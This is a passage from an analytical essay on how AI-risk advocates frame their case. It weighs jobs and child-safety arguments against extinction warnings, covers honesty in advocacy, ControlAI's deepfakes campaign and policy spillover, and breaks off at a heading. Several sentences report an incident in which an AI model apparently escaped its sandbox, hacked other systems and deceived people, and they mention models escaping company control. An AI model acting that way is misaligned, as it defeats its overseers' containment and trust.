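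Some critics object that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with, which fits the rankings in the other tests.

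The result weakens one practical argument for substitution. An advocate who works with people worried about bias or jobs can be open about fearing extinction without making the public less worried about those problems. The result only partly settles the dispute about distraction, because Hoes and Gilardi measured only readers' worries. Legislatures have limited time, so two bills can compete for it even when readers worry about both dangers.

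Their experiments also count against the stronger claim that talk of extinction has backfired. Its supporters say public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years as warnings multiplied. They attribute these figures to the five-country survey mentioned above, which the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, carried out in June 2025. But Trippenbach and Scala work for that foundation, and their paper cites the same survey as evidence that concern about loss of control is "holding steady", at around 60% in various polls.

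The two descriptions cannot both be right if they refer to the same question. A poll from a single month cannot show a two-year trend, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll, which may have used different wording or covered different countries. Such details can change the answers a great deal. In AI Impacts' polls, people gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe when they chose from buttons marked with ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. There is no good reason to believe that concern halved unless similar people were asked the same question in the same way in both years. Steady concern isn't much of a success for the warnings either, and Trippenbach and colleagues read it as a sign that three years of publicity had failed to build a movement.

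### Leading from jobs to catastrophe in one message

An advocate can talk about both jobs and extinction in one speech, beginning with one and ending with the other. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion research company Engagious, reports on focus groups that heard such a speech. Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

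The script that worked began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then described a recent incident in which an AI system had misbehaved, and future dangers, including people using AI to cause catastrophes and AI becoming a threat by itself. It ended with six policies, including risk testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centres. Men and women of both ideologies responded well to it.

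The first version had failed at the step from present problems to future ones. It gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Distrust of the messengers may be part of the reason. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Expert opinion also did worst in AI Impacts' polls. Two very different tests therefore suggest that a list of worried authorities persuades the public less than advocates hoped when they collected signatures for the extinction statement in 2023.

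For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident, whose full extent had come to light since the first. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data online. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment that was supposed to contain it, then hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible to them. This fits the idea that extinction warnings are weak because people have seen nothing like extinction. The incident gave people an example of an AI system doing what its makers had tried to prevent, though it did not threaten anyone's extinction.

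The second script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the risks sound like science fiction, after which participants began to bring up films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. It also dropped the complaint that AI makes people dumber, which had not worked because users did not think it was happening to them, and said instead that AI is dehumanising. The incident probably accounts for most of the improvement, but its effect cannot be separated from the effects of these changes. Engagious does not say how many people took part. It also does not say who paid for the research, so readers cannot tell what result the client was hoping for.

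Engagious assumed that a speaker should win people over with present harms before mentioning catastrophe. Both scripts followed that order, so the groups never heard a speech that opened with the Hugging Face incident and moved straight to loss of control. The research shows that this order can work, but not that a speech needs to begin with jobs and data centres.

The sequence is also a milder tactic than leaving extinction out. It may still be substitution, but a listener who stays to the end hears about the threat from AI itself and can weigh it.

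The groups also heard an opposing script about how AI would transform health, food production and the economy, and they did not believe many of its claims. Unlike the objections in AI Impacts' first poll, this script apparently described AI's benefits more than it rebutted the risk arguments directly, so it was a fairly easy test of those arguments. Participants raised more serious objections themselves. Conservatives preferred particular measures to "more regulation" in general, and some conservative men worried that China would face no limits if the United States restrained itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to flout any rules, or the government to enforce them badly.

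Real or realistic examples may help more generally. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with short stories about AI, written with ChatGPT's help in 2023, and suggests that vivid stories can raise concern, particularly if they show how the danger affects individual people. But the doomed therapist message in the American survey was also a human story, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that plain statements of tangible risks did better than storytelling. The Hugging Face narrative had the advantage of being a story about a real event.

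### The comparison nobody has made

These studies make it likely that most people, on first hearing, respond more to concrete harms than to extinction. That is some support for substitution, but an advocate who wants a safety-testing law needs to know which argument wins more support for that law, and none of the studies measured this. The American survey was about messages, the British petition was for AI regulation in general, and the AI Impacts and Harvard studies were about how likely a catastrophe was. None of them tested legislators, some of whom hear about extinction directly from campaigners.

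The closest evidence on particular laws comes from Engagious' first round, in which participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If the wider public is like them, advocates have little need to choose an argument that will make people favour testing, because people already do. But the issue lacks salience, and these studies do not show whether any message would lead people to rank AI above, say, the cost of living when they vote.

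In these tests, researchers also never told people that the speaker had another main reason. A single experiment could cover much of this. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive a message about jobs, a message about extinction, a sequence that leads from one to the other, the jobs message followed by the speaker's main reason, or no message. Everyone would then answer questions about whether they support a specific testing law, how much they trust the speaker and how high they rank AI among other issues. If about half of people favour the law, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point difference in support between two groups. The five groups would total about 22,000 people, slightly fewer than Broockman, Kalla and colleagues recruited for their trials on other political issues.

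## When giving a reason that is not one's own deceives

Suppose an advocate tells a legislator, "We need this law to protect jobs." The claim is true, because some people would lose their jobs without the law, but the advocate's main reason is the risk of extinction. The legislator will probably conclude that the advocate worries most about jobs, although the advocate never said so.

### Saying, implying and keeping quiet

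The philosopher of language Jennifer Saul distinguishes lying from misleading. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), she defines a liar, roughly, as someone who knowingly says something false, intending to deceive. A deliberately misleading speaker uses a true statement to lead the audience to a false conclusion. Saul's 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* gives the example of Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." If the affair had ended by then, the present-tense statement was true, but listeners could easily take it to mean that there had never been one.

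The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners reach such conclusions. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, and so is offering information that is relevant and as full as the conversation needs. The legislator can therefore reason that someone who asks for a law will mention whatever matters most to them about it. This person mentioned jobs, so jobs must be the reason. Grice used the term *implicature* for a conclusion that a speaker invites in this way without stating it.

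A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. The advocate could say, "We need this law to protect jobs, although that isn't the main reason I want it." That would sound odd but be consistent, so "We need this law to protect jobs" does not by itself state the advocate's motive. The advocate would be lying, however, if they said "I want this law mainly because of jobs," since that sentence is a claim about their motive.

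How strongly the sentence implies a motive depends on who is speaking. People don't assume that a barrister's best argument is the barrister's own reason for wanting the client to go free. Congressional staff who meet lobbyists all day probably don't assume this about lobbyists' arguments either. But when a campaigner at a town meeting begins "as a parent", listeners are more likely to infer that the reason given is the campaigner's own.

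An advocate can also foresee a false belief without relying on it. If the legislator backs the law because it would protect jobs, the argument has worked, whatever they think about the advocate's motives. Another legislator might back the law only because the advocate seems to be an ordinary worried worker with no wider agenda, in which case the pitch depends on the false belief. A good test is whether the pitch would still succeed if the listener knew the advocate's main reason.

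Saul also describes negligent misleading, in which a speaker takes too little care over what listeners will infer from a true statement. In her example, an official truthfully announces that confirmed COVID-19 rates are falling, without considering that a shortage of tests could explain the fall. An advocate who never considers what legislators will infer about her motives could be negligent in the same way.

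An advocate who doesn't mention their worry about extinction is usually not deceiving anyone, since everyone leaves out most of what they believe. The omission becomes deceptive when the listener has good reason to expect to be told. A legislator who asks "Is there anything else behind this?" has such a reason, and so does a coalition partner about to lend the campaign its name. Answering the legislator with "no" would be a lie, and answering "Jobs matter enormously in your district" would be misleading, because the legislator would hear it as a no.

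### Whether misleading is better than lying

Advocates who defend themselves by pointing out that they never said anything false assume that misleading people is less bad than lying to them. Saul (2012) rejects this in *Just go ahead and lie*. She thinks that misleading people is no better, all else being equal, and that someone who feels a need to deceive might as well lie, except in certain special contexts.

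One defence of the usual view, inspired by Kant, is that a liar is fully responsible for the false belief, while a misled listener shares the responsibility because they draw the last inference themselves. Saul replies by comparing two mugging victims, one who keeps to safe areas and one who wanders through dangerous areas with a bulging wallet on show. The second victim's carelessness helped bring about the mugging, but the mugger is no less to blame. A reviewer of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a listener has to form the false belief, whereas a victim need not do anything to be mugged. This objection has little force in the case of the sentence about jobs, because a legislator who infers a motive from it has only done what people must do to follow any conversation.

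Webber (2023) describes Clea Rees's view that misleading is generally worse than lying. Listeners have to trust both what a speaker says and what the speaker implies, and Rees argues that a misleading speaker exploits both kinds of trust, while a liar exploits only one. Webber thinks lying is generally worse. One argument for this is that a legislator who catches an advocate in a misleading implication can still rely on what the advocate says outright, and can ask more direct questions in future. A legislator who catches the advocate in a lie can't rely on the answers to direct questions either.

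According to MacAulay and Stainton's (2013) review of *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, Saul accepts that lying is worse than misleading in some special contexts, including the witness stand and political interviews. Audiences there presumably know to hold speakers to their exact words. So even Saul could agree that a campaigner in a television interview has some reason to mislead rather than lie, though that would not make the misleading answer acceptable.

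In the jobs example, the legislator has a false belief about the advocate, but everything the legislator believes about the law may be true. That makes the deception less harmful than a false claim about what the law would do. It can still matter, because someone who knows an advocate's main reason can better predict what the advocate will ask for next.

### Whether the stated reason must be one's own

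Political philosophers have argued about sincerity largely in connection with religion. A believer might oppose a law because of scripture but argue against it in secular terms. The dispute belongs to the theory of *public reason*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the theory holds that the rules of common life must be justifiable in some sense to everyone who has to live under them.

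John Rawls, the idea's main developer, argues in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) that people use political power properly only when they sincerely believe the reasons they would offer for it are sufficient, and reasonably think other citizens might accept those reasons. A sufficient reason need not be a person's main reason. In the earlier invented example, bioweapons alone would justify a testing law, so an advocate who argues from them meets Rawls' standard. An advocate who argues only from jobs fails it, because jobs are worth only 5 points against costs of 20.

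Rawls has a separate category, *conjecture*, for arguments whose premises the speaker does not hold. The speaker starts from what they take to be another person's basic beliefs and tries to show that those beliefs support the conclusion. Rawls insists that the speaker say openly that they are doing this and that the premises are not their own. For example, the advocate could tell a legislator, "I wouldn't back this law for the sake of jobs, but you put jobs first, and it would protect some." Rawls had larger aims in mind, such as showing members of a faith that they can accept constitutional democracy, so applying conjecture to a testing law is a stretch. But his condition of openness is still useful here, because it removes the false implication that the reason is the speaker's own.

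Rawls applied the duties of public reason to judges, officials, candidates and their campaign managers. He exempted civil society and the media, so a volunteer for a non-profit does not break his rules by arguing about AI's effect on jobs, even if that is not the volunteer's own reason for concern. A legislator who repeats the argument in a debate might break them, unless the legislator considers the argument sufficient.

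Rawls also gives religious believers a principled reason to offer arguments beyond scripture, which other citizens cannot reasonably be expected to accept. This reason doesn't apply to advocates who fear extinction. Not wanting everyone to die is among the most widely shared political values, and the rest of their argument consists mostly of disputed factual claims about machines. They leave extinction out because it does badly in message tests. An argument from the value of trillions of possible future lives might be closer to a religious doctrine, but people can object to the death of everyone now alive without it.

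*Judicial Sincerity* (2008), by Micah Schwartzman, a legal philosopher at the University of Virginia, separates sincerity from candour. Roughly, sincere speakers give only reasons that they believe, and candid speakers also don't hold back other reasons that matter. An advocate who argues from a real concern about bioweapons but doesn't mention a further worry about extinction is sincere but not candid. According to the profile *Micah J. Schwartzman*, he regards sincerity, candour and truthfulness as crucial to the integrity of politics and law, but he has also defended conjecture against the charge of insincerity.

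One case for requiring sincerity in political debate has two premises. Debate improves laws only if refuting a bad argument can change somebody's mind, and people who argue insincerely won't change theirs, because they never relied on the argument. The second premise largely holds for substitution. If someone refuted the bioweapons argument, the advocate in the example would still have 65 points of support and not change position. But the first premise requires only that somebody change their mind, and the legislators who vote can. If they backed the law because of bioweapons, the law would lose their votes if that argument were refuted. Insincerity therefore does the most damage among the people who decide, which is a reason to ask more of legislators than of campaigners, as Rawls does.

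*Motive Matters*, an essay on liberalism and insincerity, gives a harder example. Its author imagines someone who opposes affirmative action out of plain dislike of black people. Respectable arguments against the policy exist, but they don't move this person, and the author thinks it obvious that such a person is not taking part reasonably in public debate. The example shows that a motive can matter even when the arguments are respectable. However, much of its force comes from the motive being shameful, and few listeners would think a hidden fear of extinction wicked, though many would find it strange.

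*Convergence* theorists such as Gerald Gaus hold that citizens do not need to share reasons for a law. The law can be legitimate if each person has good enough reason to accept it by their own standards. A trade unionist could support a testing law because of jobs and a general because of bioweapons, even if neither cared about the other's reason. *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement* (Tyndal 2019) contrasts these theorists with defenders of the *consensus* model, who accept only public reasons that rest on shared standards.

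Convergence is more favourable to the jobs pitch than Rawls' standard is, but it matters why the advocate thinks the argument is weak. Suppose the advocate expects the law to save 2,000 jobs but gives this only 5 points because other things matter more to them. A trade unionist might reasonably give the same 2,000 jobs 40 points, and so have a sufficient reason to support the law. But the advocate might instead give jobs 5 points because they doubt the law would save more than a handful. A trade unionist who relied on the pitch would then be making a factual mistake that the advocate could have corrected, and would not have a good reason by their own standards. Gaus has also defended a form of sincerity, so convergence does not permit advocates to misstate their motives.

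### Coalitions that agree on a rule

The strongest defence of coalitions between people who fear extinction and people who don't comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) observes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Two judges might both hold that a company must warn customers about a defect, one because warnings reduce accidents cheaply and the other because customers have a right to know. Sunstein regards such agreements as an important source of social stability and a way for people who differ to show each other respect. In his lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggests that they also play a large part in democratic discussion.

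Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy, where people concerned with present harms and people concerned with the long term have tended to form separate communities. They propose that the two groups work together on policies both want, without resolving their deeper disagreement. This makes most sense if action is urgent and the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. They call this approach a stopgap and accept that a critic could deny that AI issues are urgent enough to need one.

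The members must also really agree on the policy. Stix and Maas warn against sloppy wording such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which people can sign without agreeing on anything in particular. A coalition for a law requiring an outside test of every model above a stated capability level has agreed on something much more definite.

Sunstein's defence also seems to depend on people knowing that they disagree. The two judges know that their principles differ and choose not to argue about them, which is why their silence can be a form of respect. Partners in a campaign who don't know that some members' main reason is the risk of extinction haven't made that choice. They need to know about that reason, but they don't need to hear the whole argument behind it. Once they know, the coalition's leaflets can keep to the reasons everyone shares without deceiving any partner.

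### What a hand-picked argument tells a listener

A true argument can be weaker evidence than it appears if the speaker picked it from many. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The listener's conclusion should depend on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

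If the speaker picked those three flips in advance, each head is twice as likely to have come from the coin that favours heads. The odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, so the listener should be 89% sure that the coin favours heads. But the speaker might have looked at all ten flips, intending to report any three heads. A coin that favours heads gives at least three heads in ten flips 99.7% of the time, and a coin that favours tails does so 70.1% of the time. The odds are then only about 1.4 to 1, and the listener should be 59% sure. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability that the coin favours heads is only 6%.

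The same reasoning applies to arguments for a testing law. Suppose a listener starts out thinking the law equally likely to be good or bad. Each of ten possible arguments for it independently has a two-thirds chance of sounding convincing if the law is good and a one-third chance if it is bad. A listener who comes across one argument at random and finds it convincing should become 67% sure that the law is good.

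Now suppose that an advocate tests all ten and presents one that sounds convincing. The chance that at least one sounds convincing is 99.998% if the law is good and 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98.3%, if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the listener should then be only 50.4% sure that the law is good (0.99998 / (0.99998 + 0.983)). The same argument is almost worthless as evidence here, because the advocate would nearly always have found something convincing to say, whether the law was good or bad.

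Real arguments are less independent than this, and few advocates have ten to choose from, so the discount is usually smaller. An advocate's main reason is also open to doubt, because people can talk themselves into things. But a listener who hears it at least learns what convinced someone who has spent time on the subject. An argument that won a message test is better evidence of what the audience likes.

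The usual reply, that a sound argument is sound no matter who offers it, is right about anything the listener can check. If an untested model really might help someone make a pathogen, it doesn't matter that an advocate mentions this because it polls well. In the same essay, Yudkowsky warns readers not to dismiss every unwelcome argument as filtered. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to think a hostile speaker is hiding new ones, so they still have to consider the facts the speaker has presented.

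The reply is weaker for someone who is new to the subject and hears from only one side. They can check that a model might help with a pathogen, but to decide whether to support a testing law, they also need to know its drawbacks and the arguments that the advocate left out. Courts deal with this by hearing two opposing sides, each with a motive to bring up what the other omits. In a debate over a testing law, AI companies that oppose it will readily attack the argument about jobs, but they have much less reason to mention the risk of extinction. If the law's supporters leave that risk out too, legislators may not hear about it.

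### ControlAI's deepfakes campaign

ControlAI, a group that now campaigns against extinction risk, campaigned for a ban on deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024. It defined deepfakes as AI-generated voices, images or videos that are made without the subject's consent and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. According to the group's own *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 UK legislators endorsed its policy, and it led an international coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights organisations among the coalition's members. In ControlAI's policy report, *Combatting deepfakes*, Miotti and Wasil (2024) proposed legal liability for everyone involved, from AI model developers and companies that rent out computing power to the people who make the fakes.

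In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, called the campaign misleading and thought it had exaggerated the danger with cherry-picked statistics. Habryka also guessed that ControlAI had made it in bad faith, because the group's real aim was to slow AI down. Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's later campaign on extinction risk, rejected the charge and defended the earlier campaign's claims about fraud and sexual images. Alfour asked how serious Habryka thought the campaign had made deepfakes seem, and which words had given that impression.

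Exaggeration and bad faith are separate charges, because people can exaggerate a danger they sincerely fear or accurately describe one they hardly care about.

The exaggeration is easier to check. ControlAI's call for a ban, *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), states that deepfake fraud increased by 3,000% from 2022 to 2023. The figure comes from Onfido, a company that verifies people's identities online, and TNW's *Deepfake fraud attempts are up 3000% in 2023* (2023) reports it as a rise in *attempts*. Many attempts fail, and the figure covers only Onfido's customers. The rise also began from a low base. In *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025), Koch, who leads Onfido's AI team, writes that the company saw its first deepfake attempt in 2021. A 3,000% rise could be an increase from 10 attempts to 310 or from 100,000 to 3.1 million.

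Cruder tricks than deepfakes were still much more common in 2023. Onfido uses "liveness" checks to establish that a real person is in front of the camera, and in more than 80% of attacks on these checks, the attacker filmed a video playing on a screen. Koch's article argues that deepfakes will not bring about a fraud apocalypse. Koch's employer sells protection against deepfakes, so it gains both from publishing alarming figures and from reassuring customers that its product works.

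Habryka is therefore right about this statistic. ControlAI left out the word "attempts" and generalised from one company, which made its sentence misleading at best. ControlAI may have been careless rather than dishonest, and the full report cites Onfido, so readers could check. Other parts of the report are more solid. It describes more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school whose classmates made sexual deepfakes of them, and a fake phone call in which Joe Biden seemed to discourage people from voting in a primary. Many people with no opinion about extinction would want a law against both.

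The charge of bad faith depends on what ControlAI's staff believed. Habryka offered to show that, leaving extinction aside, substantial regulation of AI because of deepfakes would be a bad idea. Even if Habryka succeeded, that would not prove bad faith, because people can be sincerely wrong about costs and benefits.

Some public evidence suggests that deepfakes appealed to people in this circle as a first step. In a January 2024 TIME interview with Billy Perrigo, *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, argued for the same kind of liability. He proposed starting with deepfakes "because this is a very politically popular position", and hoped that politicians who dealt with them might then manage the risks from AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. Leahy was not speaking for ControlAI, but anyone who read the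 headline could see how the two causes might be connected. The Future of Life Institute's involvement was another clue for the coalition's partners, because it had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training.

ControlAI's own documents were less open. Miotti and Wasil end their report by calling for a broad set of AI policies and citing two of their earlier papers, but the word "extinction" appears in the report only in the title of one of those papers. The *Campaign Statement* that politicians supported does not mention extinction. Alfour has since explained that ControlAI began with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, partly to start bringing in funding, and that it talked about extinction risk in that period, among many other things. Alfour also thinks it is dishonest for people in AI policy who believe in extinction risk not to make that abundantly clear.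 The campaign's public statement does not meet that standard, though its staff may have done so in conversation.

The public evidence is enough to criticize the 3,000% statistic, but not to conclude that anyone acted in bad faith. Settling that would take evidence from the time. Internal plans might show whether ControlAI's staff thought a ban was worthwhile even if it did nothing about extinction. If they did, deepfakes were a strong secondary reason; if not, they were a weak one. Drafts might show whether anyone knew that the 3,000% figure was based on attempts at a single company. The 64 legislators could say what ControlAI told them in person, and whether knowing more about its motives would have changed their minds. They knew what they were supporting, since the statement's only demand is legal liability for deepfakes. So even if ControlAI misled them about its motives, it did not mislead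 them about the policy.

### Which pitches each theory permits

The table applies these theories to the four ways of arguing for a testing law, assuming that the advocate's changed vocabulary still conveys the same argument.

| Standard | Changed vocabulary | Strong secondary reason (bioweapons) | Weak reason (jobs) | Falsehood (electricity bills) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not lie | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the law would protect some jobs | No |
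| Do not mislead people either | Yes | Yes, unless it is meant to pass for the main reason | Yes, unless it is meant to pass for the main reason or a strong one | No |
| Offer only reasons you think sufficient (Rawls) | Yes | Yes | Only as open conjecture | No |
| Do not hold back reasons that matter (candour) | Yes | Only with the main reason | Only with the main reason | No |
| Give people reasons that are good by their own standards (convergence) | Yes | Yes, if it is enough for the listener | Yes, if it is enough for the listener and the facts are right | No |
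| Agree on the rule and leave principles aside (Sunstein) | Yes | Yes, if partners know that reasons differ | Yes, if partners know that reasons differ and some hold this one | No |

An advocate who discloses that their main reason is fear of extinction is still lying about electricity bills. The same disclosure makes the bioweapons pitch much less deceptive, since the main reason is all the advocate conceals there. For the jobs pitch, the advocate also has to admit that they find the argument weak, because otherwise a listener could still think that jobs are a strong secondary reason.

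Disclosure also has to reach the listener in time. Rawls lets citizens bring religious doctrines into political debate if they also give public reasons "in due course", and he leaves open whether that means the same day or later. For an advocate, a sensible deadline is before the listener acts on the argument by voting for a bill, signing a petition or joining a coalition. A frank admission on a podcast does not meet that deadline if the legislator never hears it.

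Even prompt disclosure only partly solves the problem of filtered evidence. A legislator who learns that the advocate fears extinction can ask about it, but still doesn't know how many other arguments the advocate tried before choosing the one about jobs. To correct for that, the legislator would also need to know that the jobs argument did best in a message test, and which arguments it was tested against.

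## Which policies each argument leads to

An argument that persuades people to support regulating AI also shapes what they think the regulation should do. Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, wrote in *Framing* (1993) that people who frame an issue pick out a problem and its cause, judge whoever is responsible, and recommend a remedy. A parent who hears that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide will probably want companies to keep such chatbots away from teenagers. The story gives the parent no reason to think about testing an unreleased model that might evade its makers' control.

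Governments also choose remedies that suit the danger that alarmed them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in 2026 that American policy had become "dramatically over-indexed on cyber as a threat model". Officials had been alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and they settled on giving it to defenders early so that they can patch the flaws before anyone else gets the model. Leicht pointed out that a head start would be of little use against a model that could design pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against everything it might design.

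### From chatbot suicides to safety testing

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose survey put jobs and children first and extinction last, think the remedies for different dangers overlap enough that the choice of argument does not matter much. In the *spillover* they hope for, anger about a harm such as chatbot suicides makes AI a more prominent issue. Legislators then hear demands from several groups at once and pass rules that go beyond the original complaint. The suicides could plausibly lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency with protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against catastrophic risks.

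They draw on the example of environmental policy, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply eventually merged into a single cause. They use the comparison as a way of thinking about AI, not as a prediction.

The regulator a chatbot law creates is the part most likely to carry over to other AI risks. Testers might pose as a suicidal teenager to find out how a chatbot treats one, but they would need quite different experiments to find out whether a model would resist being switched off. A regulator that already had the power to demand access to a model, delay its release and hire people who understand it would only have to add those experiments, whereas legislators without such a regulator would have to start from nothing.

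How much carries over also depends on which models the law covers. A law about chatbots normally applies to products that the public uses. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the really frightening scenarios involve models that a company uses only internally, which someone might steal or which might escape the company's control, as in the Hugging Face incident. A rule that requires testing at release would miss those models, and it could encourage companies to keep their strongest systems in-house, where outsiders see less of them.

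Trippenbach and colleagues warn that spillover may never happen. Campaigns could get no further than age restrictions, parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving any regulator the power to deal with larger risks. Companies could also portray the whole subject as a moral panic. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules, and to keep pushing after the first law passes.

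Some of the responses so far have been shallow. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the companion-chatbot company Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a wave of lawsuits, and two US senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. These measures may protect children, but they wouldn't help anyone control a more capable model.

California went further in 2025, passing a law on companion chatbots and, in the same session, SB 53, which requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 probably grew out of earlier arguments about catastrophe rather than spillover from concern about chatbots. Its supporters had been making those arguments all along, and the governor had vetoed a stronger bill on advanced models the year before.

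Switching to a more persuasive argument helps only if the law it leads to is likely enough to include the policy the advocate wants. As a rough example, suppose an advocate who argues from extinction has a 10% chance of getting a testing law this year, while one who argues from child safety has a 40% chance of getting some law on chatbots. The second advocate is more likely to get testing only if a chatbot law would have more than a 25% chance of including it, since 40% × 25% = 10%.

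A weak law might also use up legislators' interest in AI. Suppose that each advocate can try again next year only if no law passes this year, and that the second try has a 10% chance of producing a testing law. The extinction advocate's overall chance is then 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%. The child-safety advocate gets 6% from the second year (60% × 10%), so matching 19% takes another 13% from the first year, which means about a third of the chatbot laws must include testing. Without the second try, a quarter would be enough. In this example, the lost second chance matters less than what the first law contains.

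### Britain's Online Safety Act

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing large amounts of harmful material online, and her father spoke publicly about how Instagram's algorithm had pushed it to her. A coroner later found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. The essay argues that these events turned a complaint about bad content into one about how companies design their platforms, and that the Act that followed was far broader than the case that prompted it.

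The Act has grown. It required platforms to moderate content and check ages, and it lets ministers add priority offences without a new law. The regulator, Ofcom, can also extend its codes without one. In 2026 the government added a 48-hour deadline for taking down intimate images and a power to restrict children's access to whole categories of service. It also extended the Act to AI chatbots after people used Grok to make fake intimate images.

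The Act has also survived considerable opposition. Users bypass the age checks with VPNs, Wikipedia took the government to court, Reform UK calls the Act censorship, and more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it. Parliament debated repeal and rejected it. The essay acknowledges all these flaws and attributes the Act's survival to the cross-party popularity of child safety.

The chronology is more complicated than the essay implies. The government published a strategy on internet safety in October 2017, the month before Molly Russell died, and introduced the bill in March 2022, six months before the coroner reached a conclusion. Her father's campaign added urgency to a plan that officials were already working on. The Act's breadth may be due as much to those officials as to public anger, which suggests that advocates who hope for spillover should have a draft ready.

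Every addition to the Act that the essay lists concerns harmful content or children's access to it. Even the extension to chatbots deals with what they show or make for their users, and does not require anyone to test whether a model would escape human control. California's privacy law, the essay's American example, grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Voters later strengthened it and about 20 states copied it, but it is still about privacy. These cases are good evidence that a popular cause can keep a law in force and expand it, but they give little reason to think the law will come to cover a different kind of danger, a claim the essay itself calls "unproven".

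### Jobs

People who expect AI to take their jobs want to keep them or have another income, and nearly all the remedies Leicht discussed with ChinaTalk serve one of those purposes. In past upheavals, governments have offered older workers wage insurance or early retirement. They could also pay for retraining or subsidise firms to hire young graduates. Leicht tentatively considers hiring subsidies the least bad option. Professions with strong lobbies will ask for laws that reserve their work for humans.

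To pay for all this, Leicht would raise corporate income tax rather than tax *tokens*, the small units of text that AI models process, because a token tax would also penalize firms that keep their staff and buy AI to help them. A government could adopt all of these policies without learning whether the next model is safe.

Much higher unemployment might lead to more drastic policies. Leicht thinks a pause on *deploying* AI "definitely follows from 10% unemployment", but doubts that a pause on *developing* it does. Voters would be frightened because AI was suddenly everywhere, and the obvious response would be to stop the rollout. Companies could still build better models and use them internally. For someone mainly worried about extinction, that could be worse than no pause, since the dangerous work would continue and fewer outsiders would see the results.

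However, AI companies need customers, or at least investors who expect customers. A serious ban on deployment would cut off the money for training. Leicht himself thinks the most likely result of a pause to protect jobs would be a collapse in investment, which would slow development whether or not anyone intended it. He also doubts that politicians would knowingly crash the stock market, so development would probably slow this way only if they didn't foresee the crash.

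The evidence on jobs is mixed. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people American employers lay off in an ordinary month. The true number may be lower, since Leicht thinks some firms blame AI for layoffs with other causes.

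Layoff figures may miss AI's effect on jobs, though. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap comes from people firms never hired, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause. It is hard to be sure of the cause because the comparison also reflects everything else that has changed since then, such as interest rates. An advocate can reasonably say that AI may be closing off entry-level office work, but the claim that it has already caused mass unemployment is false.

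### Data centres

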